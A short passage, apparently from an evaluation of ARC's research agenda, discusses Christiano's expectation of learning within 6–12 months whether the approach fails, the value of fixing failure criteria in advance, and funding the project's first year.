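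Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6–12 months. ARC's researchers would benefit fully from this only if they decided beforehand what would count as failure. Otherwise they could always change the method and continue, as they have before. Good results on small trained networks could also justify far more researchers than ARC has now. Funders can therefore pay for the project's first year without first deciding whether to accept Christiano's 10% estimate for the whole project.
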